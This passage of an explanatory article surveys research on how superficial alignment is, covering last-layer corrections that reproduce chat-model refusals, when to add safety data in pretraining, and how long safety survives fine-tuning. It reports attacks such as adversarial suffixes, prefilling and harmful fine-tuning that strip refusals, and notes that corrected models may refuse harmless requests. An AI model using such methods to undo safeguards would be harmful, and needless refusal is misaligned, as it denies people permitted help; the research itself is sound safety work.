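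Post-training raised the scores further. In SmolLM3, the best result rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Post-training had a larger effect on the program length needed to get near the best score. For the post-trained checkpoints, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (just over a kilobyte) scored almost no better.

For pretrained SmolLM3 on GSM8K, the score levelled off only when the program reached about 50 billion bits. That is roughly the size of the model, since 3 billion weights at 16 bits each come to 48 billion bits. A program that long can contain a complete fine-tuned copy of the model, so this result gives no evidence that adapting the model takes little information.

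Another explanation for the collapse in length after post-training is that the models had already been trained on problems like those in the tests. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that both developers had included the training data for GSM8K and IFEval in their post-training. The team ran two further tasks to separate this effect from the general effect of post-training.

#### What program length leaves out

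Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program. Researchers can only find a program that works and conclude that the shortest one is at most that long. Such results can support the hypothesis for a given task, but they can't refute it, because there may always be a shorter program that nobody has found.

The definition also ignores running time. A program with the rules of chess and an instruction to practice against itself is very short, but it could run for weeks and produce a very strong player. Similarly, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the problems and answer checker may take up little space while the training takes days. Training can therefore be "superficial" in this sense even if it takes a long time and the model learns from it.

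I would add that none of the main tasks (mathematics, translation and instruction following) concerns safety.

The same method could measure how much information it takes to make a model refuse reliably or stop refusing. The team suggests using the method to judge how dangerous it is to release a model's weights.

### What a new last layer can do

Chen and colleagues define "superficial" by location. In a language model, a final matrix $W$ turns the last layer's activations $h$ into a score for every possible next token. The team froze everything in a Llama 2 base model except this matrix. They then trained a correction $\Delta W$ so that

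$$(W + \Delta W)\,h$$

gave next-token probabilities as close as possible to those of Meta's chat version. Whatever the corrected model gains, it gains without any change in how its earlier layers process the text.

| Test | 7B base | 7B, new last layer | 7B chat | 13B base | 13B, new last layer | 13B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score on AdvBench (lower is better) | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
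| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 34% | 66% | 68% | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| School mathematics | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |

The new last layer recovered all of the chat model's gain on the two safety tests. On average, it recovered 78% of the gain in truthfulness and 58% of the gain in mathematics. It recovered 94% of the truthfulness gain at 7B but only 67% at 13B.

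On one bakery problem, the corrected model laid out its solution in careful steps, much like the chat model, but made the kind of arithmetic mistake that the chat model avoided. It correctly worked out the three subtotals as $204, $160 and $330, then added them up to $894 instead of $694.

Safety is so much easier because a base model's activations already carry much information about whether a request is harmful, and a new last layer can use it to start an apology. An answer that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal. Chen and colleagues found that the base and chat models differed most over about the first ten tokens of a response, and that the new layer removed nearly all of the difference there. When they attached the layer to a model whose safety training had been undone, it restored 88% of the effect.

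The two safety tests penalize harmful answers but not needless refusals. The corrected models didn't refuse everything, or their mathematics scores would have fallen, but they could still have refused many harmless requests that sound alarming.

The experiment also shows only that changing the last layer *can* produce refusals, not that ordinary post-training works this way. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that post-training altered weights in early layers and changed how a model approaches a question, which affected the quality of its judgments. It concludes that the superficial alignment hypothesis holds for how a model represents a text, but not for the model as a whole.

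### Safety data at different points in pretraining

If safety is a thin layer added in post-training, what a model learned about harm earlier shouldn't matter much. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. Some models got safety data from the start of pretraining, others only after 20% or 60% of it, and others never.

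The safety data came from harmful web pages. The team used versions that another model had rewritten to explain the danger, and turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses. In one set of runs, they also scattered a special marker through harmful text so that the model would learn to associate the two. Before the safety data was introduced, each model trained only on text that had passed a safety filter. The model that never got safety data therefore trained on safer text than an ordinary model does, and the study has no model trained on unfiltered text throughout.

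Ordinary sampling picks each token from the model's ten most probable candidates. The harm marker makes possible an alternative algorithm called SafeBeam, which generates ten continuations in parallel and discards the half that the model predicts are most likely to lead to the marker.

| Model tested | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
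| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| Under attack with optimized nonsense suffixes | little difference | 20% or 60% |

All the models went through the same instruction tuning, which included refusals. With ordinary sampling, those that had trained on safety data from the middle of pretraining were still safer afterwards than the one that had trained without it. The differences were clearest after one pass of fine-tuning on school mathematics. So a model's final safety depends on training that happened long before the final phase.

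An early start probably helps SafeBeam because it gives the model longer to learn the link between the marker and harmful text, which SafeBeam relies on. Linear probes also separated safe from harmful text better in models that had started earlier, especially with the marker. Why a delay works better with ordinary sampling is less clear. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may absorb safety data more deeply once it has a stable grasp of language, but they did not test this.

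An earlier start also means more safety data, but starting at 0% wasn't best everywhere, as it should have been if only quantity mattered. However, the error bars for ordinary sampling come from repeated sampling, not repeated pretraining, so the gap between starting at 20% and at 60% could be due to chance differences between pretraining runs. The broader finding that some safety data beats none is better supported. Adding safety data also caused no visible loss of ability. Average scores on seven benchmarks were 37.2% with a start at 0%, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60% and 36.1% with no safety data.

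Tice and colleagues found even less need to start early. They added text about well-behaved AIs either throughout training or only in an extra stage covering the last 1%. After post-training, the model given the text throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time. The model given it only in the extra stage did so 15.2% of the time, although it had trained on only about a tenth as much of the added text. Sam and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests rather than choices in scenarios, so the best timing may differ for the two behaviors.

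### Does earlier training last longer?

Two models can behave identically after post-training and still differ in how much of that behavior they lose in later fine-tuning. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, using models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters. In one experiment, they mixed between 0% and 100% of a set of music texts into each model's pretraining data, then trained every model on the whole set until the model stopped improving. All the models ended up about equally good at predicting such text. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the models whose pretraining had included music texts had forgotten less.

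The extra exposure could explain that result, so the team also fixed the total at one pass through the music texts and varied only how they divided the texts between pretraining and post-training. Moving more of the texts into pretraining made the model worse at music right after post-training but better at retaining it later. The team recommends dividing the texts between the two stages. The study measured prediction loss on music, chemistry and general instructions, so whether refusals follow the same pattern is an open question.

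*Beyond Safe Data* comes closer to answering the question. The team pretrained 1.7B models on 100 billion tokens. After every stretch of up to about 100 words, they inserted a small classifier's short verdict on whether the preceding text was safe. They kept using verdicts in post-training so that the model would check its own answers and stop when it judged one unsafe. A comparison model learned to give verdicts only in post-training.

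The model trained to give verdicts in both stages detected 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for the model trained to give them only in post-training, though it also raised slightly more false alarms. Both held up well after harmless fine-tuning. When attackers fine-tuned on harmful examples, the model trained only in post-training soon stopped giving verdicts, while the other kept giving them for longer. Across models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, those trained only in post-training improved quickly at spotting unsafe text as size increased, so the advantage of starting early may shrink at scale, at least for recognition.

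These results assume that the developer controls fine-tuning, as a company does when it sells fine-tuning as a service. The developer mixed about 30 of its own examples into the customer's data and prompted the model to begin each answer with a verdict. Without these precautions, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. Anybody who downloads the weights can skip the precautions, and without them even safety training that began in pretraining was easy to reverse.

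Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data may be more durable than training a model to refuse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes ordinary safety fine-tuning as a fragile "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model. By contrast, 6.9B models whose developers had filtered information relevant to biological weapons out of the pretraining data still resisted after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material. An attacker would have to teach these models the missing knowledge, not just undo a refusal to use it.

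Filtering works less well when the model can infer the dangerous knowledge from things it needs to know. *Beyond Safe Data* demonstrates this in an invented world of drugs and their effects. The team removed every text that named a drug as a way to cause a given harm, but kept texts that listed harmful side effects. The model could work backwards from the side effects, and prefilling attacks succeeded 30.6% of the time. Removing every mention of harmful effects brought the success rate close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

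### How short is post-training now?

LIMA's 750,000 tokens are no longer typical. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, post-training used about 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3, 60,000 times as many as LIMA, and 37.5 billion for SmolLM3. The earlier stages were still far larger, at about 6.1 trillion tokens for Olmo 3 and 11.2 trillion for SmolLM3. Post-training used 0.7% as many tokens as the earlier stages for Olmo 3 and 0.3% as many for SmolLM3.

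The number of safety examples has grown too. The SFT mixture for Olmo 3's Instruct models, which Tice and colleagues reused, has 150,000 among its 2.15 million conversations, compared with 13 among LIMA's 1,000. But models may not need this much data, since a few hundred safety examples can be enough to produce frequent refusals.

Computing time gives a different picture, because in reinforcement learning the model has to write long attempts before it can learn from them. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) that went into each final Olmo 3 model.

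| Model | Shared base | Additional post-training | Post-training as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 246,513 | 4,169 | 1.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 246,513 | 10,046 | 3.9% |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 1,120,912 | 7,128 | 0.6% |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 1,120,912 | 96,561 | 7.9% |

These shares are slightly too low, because the base that both versions share already includes a first round of SFT on reasoning examples. Post-training the 32B reasoning model used 17 times as much energy as post-training the 32B Instruct model, and 87% of the reasoning model's total went into generating the attempts.

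Final runs are also a small part of the work. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments, failed runs and other development took 82% of all GPU-hours for the Olmo 3 family, not counting synthetic data generation. Reinforcement learning made up 17% of the total when this development work was included.

Post-training can also continue after a release. Ettinger and colleagues report that Ai2 made a later model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, by extending its best reinforcement learning run by three weeks, using 224 GPUs. The extension used up to 113,000 GPU-hours, about a tenth of what the shared base model took. Including the original nine days, post-training lasted about 30 days, compared with 47 for the base model, though it used fewer GPUs for much of that time.

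The boundary between the stages is also becoming less clear. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) goes further than adding instructions to mid-training and uses reinforcement learning during pretraining. The method splits web text into 128-token passages. An existing assistant rewrites each passage to make it safer or better, and a judge model compares the rewrite with the original and with the new model's own attempts. The new model learns mostly from the original and rewritten passages early on, and later from its own best attempts.

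When the team continued pretraining a 1.4B Llama 2 model in this way, its safety improved by 18.5% and its factuality by 36.2% relative to standard pretraining. When they trained from random weights instead, safety improved by 14.4%. It would be hard to separate pretraining from alignment in a model trained like this.
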